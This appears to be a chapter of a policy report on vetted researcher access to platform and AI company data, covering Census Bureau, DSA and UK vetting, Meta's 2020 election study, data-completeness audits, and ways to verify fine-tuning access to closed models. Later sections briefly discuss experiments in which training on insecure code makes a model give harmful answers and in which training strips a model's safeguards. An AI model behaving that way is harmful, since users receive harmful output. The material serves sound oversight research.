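| Person | Background investigation and oath | Independence from commercial interests | Qualifications or experience, training, declaration |
| Institution | Employer or other affiliation in the US | Research organisation | Accredited secure environment |
| Project | Benefit to the Census Bureau | Study of systemic risks in the EU | Public interest |
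| Location of researcher | US only | Anywhere, in principle | UK only |
| Second project | New project approval, though sworn status may still be active | Complete new application | New project accreditation only |
| Penalties | Suspension, bans, fines, prison | Loss of access | Loss of accreditation, criminal offences for unlawful disclosure |

### A rejected application

Goanta and Iamnitchi were better prepared than most applicants. Their team had two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, and two of the three had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 would work. They wanted to study paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election, when hidden influencer marketing and live streams seemed to have given some candidates an unfair advantage. The European Commission was already investigating TikTok over election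 risks.

The team asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably supply. It also asked for non-public material, including content users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

They applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator told them that they had failed five of the seven conditions:

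- They had not proved their status as researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.
- They had not written enough about their independence from commercial interests.
- They had not shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
- They had not justified the data and the time frames they asked for.
- They had not explained what they would publish, given the data protection concerns.

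The regulator rejected the evidence about the applicants, their safeguards and the amount of data they needed. The two remaining conditions are disclosure of funding and the purpose of the research, so the regulator seems to have accepted that TikTok's role in an election was a proper subject.

The language problem is the hardest to defend, since both universities could easily have confirmed that the applicants worked there. An early check of the documents could have caught it without lowering the standard. The security plan, however, was not enough, even though the team had followed the same practices that had won it research grants.

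Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that Article 40 is a "legal administrative procedure" and that the application comes from the institution, with a researcher leading it. They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A team from two universities may also need a contract dividing liability for data leaks. They write that, as citizens, they would be disappointed if Europe gave out such sensitive data without strict safeguards, and they do not ask for weaker rules.

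### Who is shut out

Journalists and independent researchers may apply for non-public data, but they fail the first condition unless a research organisation takes them on. Without one, they can request public data if they meet the conditions on commercial independence, funding, security and proportionality. A freelance reporter in this position could collect a politician's public posts but could not find out who had seen them.

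Small institutions may be eligible for access but lack the staff and equipment they need. When Coimisiún na Meán surveyed 116 researchers in spring 2025, 74% had access to legal support but only 39% had access to a secure computing environment. A third named a lack of infrastructure or legal resources as a barrier. The survey circulated through research networks, and 82% of respondents worked at universities or other academic institutions, so it may understate the difficulty for small organisations. It also found that 43% worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying the platforms, and an unaffiliated researcher has nobody to defend her if a company sues.

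The US and UK rules also exclude people who live abroad. The DSA in principle does not, and 27% of the survey's respondents worked outside the EU.

Some of these exclusions probably reduce risk. Investigators can more easily check the background of someone who has lived mostly in the US, and American courts can punish someone who lives there. An employer can discipline a careless researcher. The rule on commercial interests addresses a danger that Facebook had already faced when an academic sold its users' information to a company. But that case also shows that a university post is weak evidence that someone will keep an agreement.

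The requirement to belong to a research organisation makes most sense when researchers store the data themselves. If a university researcher works in an enclave that someone else runs, the security of her university's servers matters much less. A freelance journalist could work in the same enclave under the same supervision, with a sponsor who accepted responsibility for her. The UK proposes this kind of sponsorship for inexperienced researchers. Keeping reviewers away from the data makes errors harder to find, and the UK proposals show that a provider could vet reviewers instead of excluding them.

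### Breaches and sanctions

There is little public evidence about how often vetted researchers break the rules. ONS, the UK's statistics office, told users of its Secure Research Service that a small number had broken its access rules by connecting through their home Wi-Fi without using their organisation's protected network, some by accident and others deliberately. The notice does not mention any leaked data. ONS rarely imposes sanctions for a genuine error if the researcher reports it before investigators find it.

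The Census Bureau has a detailed scale of penalties, which depend on whether the researcher actually revealed something confidential. An economist could break the rules without doing so, for example by emailing a colleague an estimate that reviewers had not cleared but would have approved.

| Offence | Penalty for the researcher | Who else hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Suspension for a period the program's director chooses | Her center's director and her department chair or dean |
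| Second | One-year ban on applying for new projects, starting when the current one ends | Her center's director and the university president |
| Third | Loss of sworn status and a lifetime ban | Her center's director and the university president |

The Bureau can choose not to involve the dean in a first offence if it was an accident, especially if the researcher reported it herself. If she had revealed one restaurant's payroll, the Bureau would suspend her status immediately. It could then ban her for life or refer the case to the Department of Justice for prosecution. If a researcher denies making an unapproved disclosure, the Bureau consults a director from an uninvolved center before deciding.

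Two breaches within 12 months can also lead the Bureau to close the whole center, temporarily or permanently. This gives a university a strong reason to supervise its researchers, but also gives their colleagues a reason to keep quiet about a mistake. ONS is lenient with people who report themselves, which is probably a better way to learn what goes wrong.

The Bureau's handbook gives no figures on how often the Bureau has imposed these penalties. The DSA cannot provide evidence until its first vetted researchers have started work. Without counts of breaches and sanctions, outsiders cannot tell whether the rules work or violations go unnoticed.

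### Vetting people who want to train a model

An AI company could copy most of these checks but not the threat of prison, which applies to disclosing census records because Congress made that a crime. A company can write a contract, ban a researcher who breaks it and sue for damages. Stronger penalties would require a law defining the offence, such as using training access for an undeclared purpose or letting an unapproved person use the trained model.

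The researcher's institution should sign the agreement too, because a university that shares the liability has a reason to ask what its staff are training. But an AI company should not have the Census Bureau's power to punish everyone at a site, because the company could use one person's minor mistake to shut out a whole university, including the company's critics.

The UK's reusable researcher status would suit training access. A researcher could qualify once, with a body that several AI companies recognised, and then submit each experiment separately. A company could still object to an experiment, but it would find it harder to turn away a critic by questioning her qualifications. A public register would let outsiders see which researchers the scheme had accepted.

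The DSA's rule on commercial independence would need more care. People who know how to train large models have often worked for AI companies or received computing credits from them, as Betley and colleagues did from OpenAI. A strict rule could therefore exclude much of the available expertise, but a company could exploit a loose one to fill the program with sympathetic researchers. A reasonable compromise would bar people with a current financial stake in the company under study or its competitors, and require everyone else to disclose past jobs and credits.

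None of these checks is meant to detect an intention to build something harmful. The US investigation comes closest, but it is meant to decide whom the Bureau can trust with confidential records. The UK criteria test competence, and the DSA conditions test independence and care with data. A skilled researcher with a clean record, a university job and a plausible proposal could pass all three and still plan to train a model for an attack. Security clearance for work with hazardous materials may be a closer precedent. Even a good initial check would miss someone whose plans changed later, so the company would also have to monitor what approved researchers train.

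## Who should stand between the researcher and the company?

An AI company that vets its critics, hosts their experiments and reviews their results has several chances to protect itself. An intermediary between the researcher and the company can take over some of these jobs. Whether that makes the research more independent depends on which jobs the intermediary takes over and how much it can find out about the company.

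### Six jobs

Before the psychologist in Vienna can publish a study of what a video app shows teenage girls, somebody may have to:

- choose projects, by deciding whether her question justifies access to such sensitive data
- vet people, by checking her, her university and her funding
- host the secure enclave where she analyses the viewing records
- review her results before they leave it
- check the provider, by confirming that the company supplied the right records and left nothing out
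- settle disputes, if the company says it cannot supply them

Several bodies can share the job of standing between the researcher and the company. Social Science One's commission chose projects, but Facebook prepared the data and its lawyers decided what to release. Under the DSA, the national regulator chooses projects and vets researchers, a third party can host the data, and a mediator may help resolve a dispute.

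An outside body can do most of these jobs if it has enough skilled staff. To check the provider, it also needs to see inside the company, which it can do only if the company agrees or the law requires it.

### An election study with an observer

Facebook's study of the 2020 US election had an official observer, so outsiders know unusually well how it worked. The heads of Social Science One recruited the study's academic leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, in early 2020. Stroud and Tucker then picked 15 more academics to work with the company's own researchers. According to Facebook, these academics were chosen for their expertise.

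The team ran experiments on the platforms. Some users who had agreed to take part saw the newest posts first, instead of an order chosen by the algorithm. Others were paid to stay off Facebook or Instagram during the election period. In Reimagining the Internet's *Does Facebook change your politics?*, Stroud explains that researchers have to change an algorithm to learn its effects, and they need the company's cooperation to do that. Researchers who want to fine-tune a closed model depend on its owner for the same reason.

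The academics controlled the study design, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers. Before they had any data, they posted plans for more than a dozen studies to websites that recorded the date, so readers could check that nobody had changed the research questions to fit the results. They took no money from Meta and had their own publicity team. The rules also kept the findings from Meta staff outside the research team until shortly before publication.

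Meta paid for the study and did much of the practical work. According to a paper from the project (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), Meta and the survey organisation NORC collected the data, and Meta's staff wrote the code that processed it. Meta could also block work that threatened users' privacy or conflicted with its legal obligations.

The observer was Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He attended 350 online meetings and two days of in-person meetings, more than 500 hours in total, and did 41 interviews. He also read emails, drafts, the project's governing documents and the journals' reviews.

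### Independence by permission

Meta wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner agreed that the research was independent and judged it rigorous, ethical and trustworthy. But in *Science* he called this "independence by permission from Meta" and wrote that the project should not be a model for future collaborations. Hendrix interviewed him about his reasons in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023).

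Wagner thinks independent researchers should not rely wholly on the company to fund a study, and that they need the raw data. The academics working with Meta could have seen the raw data by becoming temporary employees, but they refused in order to stay independent. So they had to check code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran the analyses. Economists at the US data centers accept a status similar to temporary employment, but the Census Bureau has little to lose from their findings.

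The academics also relied on Meta's staff to tell them what was possible. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, and that another team in the project was working with a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's staff had withheld information or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

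Meta also limited the experiments. The academics could switch off existing features or change the order of posts, but Meta would not let them invent new features and test whether these reduced polarisation.

Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the papers on the platform experiments first. They had told Wagner that these experiments were the least likely to find large effects. When the papers came out, many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for the state of American politics. The order had an innocent explanation, since the experiments were the quickest to analyse and the most likely to get into a leading journal, and the academics had agreed to it. But a company that helps set the schedule can influence first impressions without changing any results.

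Wagner doubted that the academics' own safeguards would work elsewhere. Scholars in many countries cannot afford to work unpaid while raising their own money for assistants and publicity. The academics also had existing links to Social Science One, so a critic could say that Meta had vetted them in advance.

### What the participants thought

Andrew Guess, a Princeton political scientist who worked on the first four papers, was more positive. He told Grossmann (2023), in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, that the people who set up the project had shown foresight and given the academics as much intellectual freedom as possible. He thought they had "landed on a model" that also protected users' privacy and their right to refuse. According to Columbia Journalism Review, several of the researchers and Wagner himself said that Meta supplied virtually all the data they requested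 and did not try to influence the research.

Guess and Wagner disagree less than they seem to. Guess was describing the academics' freedom once Meta had agreed to the study. Wagner objects that Meta could decide whether there would be a study at all, and Stroud conceded this when she said that many more companies refuse such research than agree to it. Two years later, Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, wrote that platforms rarely collaborate on such experiments. Brendan Nyhan, another of the academics, told Reimagining the Internet that he favours transparency laws. He also thinks similar experiments could help regulators decide, for example, whether requiring platforms to show the newest posts first would do any good.

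Wagner's evidence about the data is harder to dismiss. Researchers can get almost everything they ask for and still miss something important if they do not know it exists and nobody tells them.

### University archives

In July 2023 the Social Media Archive at the University of Michigan released data from the election study, according to *Data from Facebook, Instagram study on 2020 presidential election released* (2023). Stroud said her team had worked to make the data available so that others could repeat and extend the research. An archive like this is a sensible host because it can keep the data usable after the original team has moved on and has no reason to prefer one result to another.

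But an archive can document only the files it receives. If Meta's staff had left out the network data, the archivists in Michigan could not have known, and a university has no legal power to demand missing data.

### The European body that did not arrive

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) set up a working group of academics, technology companies and civil society groups in 2021. The next year it published a draft code for sharing platform data under EU privacy law and called for an independent intermediary. According to Tech Policy Press' *Working Group Publishes New Draft Code for Researcher Access to Platform Data*, the intermediary would vet researchers, review their proposals, and assess risks and ethics. EDMO later suggested that it could also review platforms' data and codebooks and mediate disputes, which would have given it most of the six jobs. EDMO also thought the intermediary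 might reduce the platforms' legal liability, one of Facebook's main worries during Social Science One.

The proposal had support. EDMO's *Creating an Independent Intermediary Body to Facilitate Platform Research* (2023) notes that companies including Meta and Microsoft had already promised, under an EU code of practice on disinformation, to share data with vetted researchers. In May 2023 a second working group of 16 people, some of them from the platforms, began planning the organisation. By November it had set out the body's duties in IDDP's *Core Tasks and Principles for an Independent Intermediary Body* (2023).

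An undated EDMO page, *Access to Data*, still describes the body as not yet created. EDMO Ireland had asked for the Commission's delegated act to set up a transparent body of independent experts with clear roles, but the act left the main decisions to national regulators.

National regulators can order a company to supply data, which a body based on a voluntary code could not have done. But regulators could still have used technical support, which McNally (2023), in *Submission to Call for Evidence*, wanted the intermediary to provide, including by writing and maintaining codebooks. The platforms later published superficial catalogues, which suggests that this support would have been useful.

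### The UK's plan

The UK is considering a body with legal powers. The Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, an expert group that the publicly funded Smart Data Research UK set up in 2025, published its final report on 9 September 2026. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) describes three routes that the taskforce recommends. Researchers would get clearer rules for collecting public posts automatically, and users would find it easier to donate their own data. The third, and most significant, is a statutory intermediary to help manage accreditation, data governance and secure access.

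The Taskforce wants all three because each gives access to different data. The psychologist could collect the dieting videos herself and ask some girls to donate their viewing histories, but she would need the intermediary for records that only the company holds, such as the results of its internal tests. The Taskforce also called for a secure repository for the most sensitive and urgent data, and argued that intermediaries would reduce the platforms' workload (Smart Data Research UK, *Written evidence to the House of Commons Science Innovation and Technology Committee*, 2026).

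The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already lets the government create a framework for researchers' access. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, writes that the intermediary's governance, funding and technical design are still undecided, and that the Taskforce proposes to build it in stages, starting with the legal foundations.

Ofcom's *Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services* describes three kinds of intermediary the government could choose: one that arranges direct access, one that sends notices to the services, and one that runs a repository. When a company is reluctant, the power to send a binding notice matters most. A repository without that power would be in the same position as the Michigan archive.

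| Model | Who pays | Who chooses the people in charge | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Science One's commission | Foundations paid the researchers; Facebook covered its own costs | Facebook and the foundations chose the chairs | Nothing |
| 2020 election study | Meta paid for the study; the academics took no money from it | Social Science One's heads approached two academics, who chose the rest | Nothing |
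| University archive | Depends on its agreements | The university | Nothing |
| National regulator under the DSA | Depends on national law | Each EU country | Data, subject to the company's objections and the courts |
| Proposed UK intermediary | Undecided | Undecided | Depends on the law that creates it |

### What an intermediary can't see

Supporters often present intermediaries as a way to secure independence. CDT Europe's *Submission to European Commission Delegated Act on DSA Article 40 Data Access* (2023) argues for one partly because of the risks of corporate capture and government overreach. An intermediary can stop a company from choosing friendly researchers or rejecting awkward questions, but it can do much less about a company that withholds information unless it can inspect what the company holds.

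Wagner had far better access than most outsiders, but he still could not determine whether Meta's staff had been frank about the network data, because he could not see what they knew but did not tell the academics. A regulator with strong legal powers has a similar problem, since it cannot order a company to hand over records that nobody outside the company knows about.

Wagner proposes legal protection for researchers inside the companies, so they can share more data and explain more openly how their platforms work. The intermediary could also employ engineers with a right to inspect the company's systems. They would keep trade secrets confidential but could tell the public if a dataset was incomplete. Social Science One's commission had a similar duty to speak out, but it could see only what Facebook chose to show it.

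Public money and legal powers also bring a risk, because a ministry that controls the intermediary's budget may discourage studies that embarrass the government. Fixed terms would make it easier for the people in charge to resist such pressure, and publishing the reasons for every rejected project would make the pressure easier to notice.

### Who would run the training jobs?

A body for training access would need to do all six jobs. It would also need to take the researcher's examples and code, run the training on the right model, store the altered model and control who can use it.

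If the AI company does this alone, researchers will be in much the same position as the academics who watched Meta's staff on a shared screen. If a researcher wanted to test how easily training removes a model's safeguards, the company could run her job on a newer version of the model or filter its answers, and she might never find out. Someone checking the company would therefore need to confirm which model it trained, with which settings, and whether anything filtered or changed the researcher's questions or the model's answers.

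A university or public computing center could run the jobs instead, but the company would have to hand over its weights. Few companies would agree, and a thief who copied the weights could use them without any of the company's controls. Archives have experience protecting confidential files, but not necessarily anything this valuable. A more practical arrangement would leave the weights on the company's machines and have the intermediary's engineers submit the jobs and keep the logs, so that the company controls the building and the hardware but not the experiment.

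Existing types of organisation could handle most of the other tasks. A research council could choose projects through peer review, as the Social Science Research Council helped to do for Social Science One. A public authority could accredit researchers, as the UK Statistics Authority does. A regulator could settle disputes and order a company to cooperate. The people reviewing results would need to be able to recognise a dangerous method, and the outside evaluators who already test AI companies' models have some of that skill. But evaluators who depend on a company for access or income would have a reason to go easy on it.

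None of the intermediaries described above has run training jobs on a company's closed model, so the part of the body that does this would have to be new. The body should also be the single point of contact for applicants. If a research council, an accreditor, a regulator and a company's security team each had to approve an experiment in turn, researchers could face delays like those Facebook's internal departments caused.

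## How can researchers tell whether what they receive is complete and accurate?

A researcher usually can't see what a provider has left out of a dataset. Most people who have caught such omissions had something else to compare the data with.

### Half of Facebook's American users

Facebook's URLs dataset was supposed to count what everyone on the platform did with each link. According to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021), Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found in August 2021 that the dataset did not match Facebook's Widely Viewed Content Report, which ranks the links, pages and posts that the most Americans saw. He told Facebook, which admitted in September that the dataset lacked data on about half of its US users.

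According to The New York Times, the only Americans in the dataset were those who had engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear. Facebook had accidentally dropped the rest. It said data from other countries did not appear to be affected.

By then researchers had been using the flawed data for 19 months. According to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, Gary King said that Social Science One had shared the data with at least 110 researchers and that dozens of papers relied on it.

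One team had published a study of the dataset a few weeks earlier and repeated it with corrected data. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) report that the correction lowered the estimated share of clicks going to fake news in December 2018 from 10% to 7%, because the users missing from the original data clicked on fake news less often. The error had made Facebook look worse, so a cover-up is unlikely.

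Even 7% was too high. A separate panel run by the audience-measurement company Nielsen put the figure at 2.5%. The team suspected that the gap came from Facebook's rule that a link needed at least 100 public shares to enter the dataset. To test this, they kept only the Nielsen clicks on links that were also in Facebook's dataset, and the panel's figure rose to 7%. False stories that people see are more likely to be shared publicly than other links, so the rule makes them overrepresented in the dataset. Facebook's own investigation largely reproduced the result, according to *Appendix 1* (2021) to the original study.

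### A threshold that created a trend

The 100-share rule can also make sharing appear to rise or fall much more than it did. Suppose 1,000 local news stories each get 90 public shares in a month, so none enters the dataset. Facebook then changes its feed in a way that increases sharing by 20%, and the next month's 1,000 stories get 108 shares each. In the dataset, shares of local news rise from zero to 108,000, and a researcher might look for an event that suddenly increased interest in local news.

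In *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold*, Giglietto and colleagues report signs of this in 46 countries between 2017 and 2021. Shares peaked in February and March 2020, around the time the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, but they had been rising since mid-2019, before COVID-19 appeared. Monthly shares also followed almost the same path in the ten countries with the most shares, except India and, to some extent, Argentina, where a known gap in the data caused the differences. Shares would be unlikely to move together in countries with such different politics and news unless something on the platform was driving them.

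The paper attributes the pattern to changes in how Facebook ranked posts, which altered the chance that a link would reach 100 shares. Leaked company documents and press reports support this explanation but do not prove it. The team spotted the problem without a second dataset because they suspected that 46 countries should not look so alike.

### An experiment on a changing feed

In one experiment from the 2020 US election study, some Facebook users saw posts newest first, while the control group kept the feed arranged by Facebook's algorithm. Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the newest-first feed, which suggested that the algorithm was protecting people from misinformation.

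The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In that period Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithmic feed, known as "break-glass" measures, partly to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) argues that these changes altered the control group's feed and that readers could mistake the results for the effect of Facebook's normal algorithm.

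To estimate the size of the problem, they used the Facebook URLs dataset, in which untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from 3 November. As a rough illustration, if the newest-first feed had contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the algorithmic feed would have contained about 59, or 41% fewer. If the emergency changes had cut the number in the algorithmic feed by 24%, the normal algorithm would have shown about 78, or 22% fewer than the newest-first feed.

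That calculation probably overstates the effect, because the drop began almost six weeks into the experiment. The two measures also differ, since Bagchi and colleagues counted views of news sites rated poorly for accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with two or more reports against them. But election misinformation may have surged in November, in which case the emergency changes had a larger effect than the 24% drop.

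*We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that Guess and colleagues stand by their results. They point out that they had warned against simple conclusions, and their paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. But readers could not learn from that general warning that the system changed during the experiment. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* says that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. It responds to *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2025), in which two project members deny that the project gave Meta control over how researchers coded their variables. The two do agree that companies have too much power over access to data.

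The experiment still describes what the two feeds showed in the autumn of 2020, but it can't establish what Facebook's algorithm does in an ordinary month. Outsiders lack the information to correct for the difference. A leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write describes only 12 of the 63 measures. According to the memo, Meta ended one measure on 30 November and others in early December, so the control group's feed changed more than once.

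The same problem could affect a newer paper from the project. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 16,000 users in the three months around the election. Removing posts by repeat spreaders of misinformation from the feeds of half the users had no measurable effect on their beliefs or political attitudes. If the emergency measures had already reduced such posts for everyone, the two groups' feeds would have differed less than in normal times.

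### Search data without the rare searches

The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law separate from the DSA, requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines, and Google began offering a dataset in March 2024. According to PPC Land, the dataset included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. Google released figures on a result only if at least five signed-in users had seen it in the same country, on the same type of device, in the same quarter. If fewer had seen it, Google combined device types and then countries until the group reached five.

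These thresholds removed 90–100% of unique searches but only 30–40% of total search volume. A few popular searches, such as "weather", account for much of what people type, while millions of others are rare. Rivals already receive plenty of the popular searches, so they need data on the rare ones, such as "dentist open Sunday" followed by the name of a village. Only one company had licensed Google's data, and it had taken a small sample.

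Unlike most researchers, the European Commission could demand answers. Google supplied the figures on removed searches in reply to a formal request in December 2023. In March 2025 the Commission asked for a week of Irish search data so that it could test Google's method for itself. It got the data in July, found inconsistencies and received a new version in September. PPC Land reports that the statistics accompanying the new version still contained inconsistencies that Google did not address.

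On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered a different method, described in its *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Google must remove names, passwords and other rare terms from the data, along with unusually long searches. It must also place each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Rivals must keep the data in a closed environment and pass an independent audit before they receive it and every year afterwards. Google must also provide test samples so that rivals can check the data before committing to buy it.

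The privacy concern was real. While the rules were still a draft, Google said its security team had linked individual searches to named people in less than two hours. The Commission revised the measures after further testing. The Commission's decision did not find that Google had broken the law. A company can honestly choose thresholds to protect privacy and still produce useless data. But Google also benefited from giving its rivals poor data, so it was badly placed to decide how much privacy protection was enough.

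### Auditing the research interfaces

Researchers who study public posts often use an interface that the platform has built for them. In *TikTok's Research API*, Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) audited TikTok's interface by requesting details of about 260,000 videos from viewing histories that users had donated. The interface returned nothing for 70,239 of them. The researchers then looked for those videos on TikTok's public website.

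About 36% of the missing videos were private or deleted. The team recovered another 18%, partly by changing how it made requests. The interface accepts up to 100 video IDs per request, and a single deleted video could make it omit public ones from the same request. The remaining 46%, or about one in eight of all the donated videos, were public but unavailable to researchers. Some came from creators in Canada, which TikTok's documentation excludes. Others were advertisements or TikTok's own announcements, including a video with more than 30 million views in which its chief executive opposed a possible US ban. The team found no explanation for 21% of the missing videos.

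*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) used two test accounts instead of donated histories. Each account followed election content and recorded every post the platform recommended, for a total of more than 4,000. The researchers could later retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts through the official interfaces. Two accounts can't represent all users, but the platforms had recommended every post the researchers tried to retrieve.

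Much of the loss of Instagram data occurred because, for much of the study, Meta gave researchers full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers.

| Minimum number of followers | When Meta introduced it | Posts in the test feed excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before November 2024 | 49% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11% |
| 100 | November 2025 | 2% |

Deleted posts are harder to recover. At the last check of the TikTok posts, 54% of the political ones were still online, compared with 79% of the others. Both platforms require researchers to delete their copies of posts that are no longer available. This protects people who take down their own posts, but it also erases evidence of how many people saw a false video before the platform removed it.

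Different methods of collecting the same posts can also produce different results. For *WhichTok?*, Jeon, Moy and colleagues (2026) ran the same searches for a month with TikTok's interface and two tools that copy data from its website. The tools gave consistent results for a named user's videos but very different sets for keywords and hashtags. None of these sets is obviously right, because no outsider has a full list of TikTok videos.

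An audit of a platform's written rules would miss most of these faults. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) scored platforms' access policies against Article 40 and gave the top mark for a formal program with published criteria. A platform could have such a program and still omit one in eight public videos from the data it gives researchers.

### Why records go missing

| Cause | Example | What would help |
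|---|---|---|
| Error | Facebook drops users with no clear political leaning | A second source, and a duty to correct mistakes |
| Privacy filtering | The 100-share rule; Google's minimum of 30 users | A published rule, with an estimate of what it removes |
| A changing system | Emergency changes to Facebook's feed | A dated list of changes |
| Deliberate narrowing | Meta's minimum of 25,000 followers | An outside body that decides what counts as public data |

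Researchers can seldom tell from a gap in the data what caused it. Google's thresholds protected privacy but also weakened its rivals' data. TikTok may have a good reason to leave out advertisements, but its interface gave no error code to explain why a video was missing. Explanations help because researchers can often correct for a distortion they know about, as they can with the noise in Facebook's dataset.

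### What outsiders can check

Researchers can best check a provider's data against a source that the provider does not control. For example, The Markup, a news organisation, recruited and funded a panel of Facebook users who shared what appeared in their feeds.

The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) found that its panel's top 20 was similar to the one in Facebook's Widely Viewed Content Report. This similarity gave some reason to trust the report, which Giglietto had used to find the missing Americans.

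Researchers can also look for records that cannot be true, which requires no inside knowledge. Under the DSA, platforms use a public database to report their decisions to remove or restrict content. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found entries from TikTok, Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn in which the platform had apparently acted on a post before it was published. These were a small fraction of the total.

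A third method is to search for records that should be in the data. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues chose ten popular videos that TikTok's interface had failed to return and published a daily check of whether they had appeared. Researchers could also post their own videos and check whether the interface returned them. They would have to wait a few days, because TikTok says new videos can take 48 hours to appear.

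These checks work best on things that users can see. Nobody outside Meta could have learned the dates of its emergency measures by watching a feed. Bagchi and colleagues therefore want platforms to consistently disclose major changes to their algorithms. They point out that the academics in the election study had registered their plans in advance, while Meta had no duty to register changes to the system being studied. Only someone with access to Meta's internal records, such as a regulator, could confirm that a list of changes was complete.

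### Checking a training experiment

Researchers who fine-tune a closed model face similar problems. The company might give them a different version from the one its customers use, or update the model during the study. It might also remove some of their training examples or filter the fine-tuned model's answers.

| Question | What the researcher can do | What she needs from the company |
|---|---|---|
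| Is this the model that customers use? | Compare its answers with the public product's | The exact version of each |
| Did the training run as she specified? | Plant invented facts in the training examples | Logs of the method and settings |
| Did a hidden filter interfere? | Plant a different fact in each kind of example | A count of removed examples and blocked answers, with reasons |
| Did the model change midway? | Ask it the same questions every day | A fixed version and a dated list of changes |

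Planted facts would work much like planted videos. Suppose a researcher wants to repeat the experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which training on insecure code led a model to give harmful answers about other subjects. She invents a town called Orvelle, then mentions in some of the secure code examples that its town hall is blue and in some of the insecure ones that its river is called the Tamsin. If the trained model can give the colour of the town hall but not the name of the river, the company may have removed insecure examples before training.

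If a filter like that removed the worst examples, the model might stay harmless, and she would wrongly report that the training was safe. But a model can also fail to learn a planted fact for reasons other than filtering, so she should first train a model with public weights on the same examples. She also can't use planted facts to check whether the company used the right settings or trained for as long as she asked.

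A model that changed during a study would cause the same problem as Facebook's changing feed. If the company strengthened the original model's safeguards after the researcher trained her copy, comparing the two later would exaggerate the harm done by her training. She should test both versions at the same time and keep testing the original throughout the study. The company should tell her about every update, including changes to the software that filters questions and answers.

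### Are two services running the same model?

To check whether two services provide the same model, a researcher has to compare many answers from each, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution.

The test measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets. If both services run the same model, an answer from one should on average be as similar to the other's answers as to its own. The difference is:

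D = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Service A says yes 90% of the time and service B 70%. Two answers from A match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two from B with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. An answer from A matches one from B with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. D is therefore 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. If the services behaved identically, D would be zero, but an estimate from a limited number of answers would rarely be exactly zero, so the test also calculates how large a difference chance alone could produce.

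For longer answers, Gao and colleagues measured similarity by counting the places where the text matched. With an average of ten answers per question, the test had a median power of 77.4% across the changes they tried, so it usually detected a modified model but missed some. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one company's service for one of four Llama models from Meta. Eleven, some run by the same company, gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

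The result does not prove that the companies behind those endpoints were cheating, because the test cannot distinguish a model compressed to save money from one changed in some other way. The test also requires a trustworthy reference. Anyone can run Llama's published weights, but for a closed model, a researcher can only compare one of the company's services with another. If the company had altered both in the same way, the test would find no difference. For a model she had trained herself, the researcher would have no reference at all, because the only copy would be on the company's machines.

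A company that wanted to deceive a researcher could make detection even harder. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based only on text work poorly when a service makes subtle changes or sends only some requests to a different model. The probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word provide stronger evidence, but many services don't reveal them. The paper also considers secure hardware that can certify which model it is running.

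More simply, an inspector inside the company could calculate a digital fingerprint of the file of weights, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and compare it with the fingerprint of the model that customers use. The researcher would not need to see the weights. The inspector would still have to confirm that the company was running that file, and check separately for filters on the model's inputs or outputs.

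## How do providers narrow or end access, and does a legal duty stop them?

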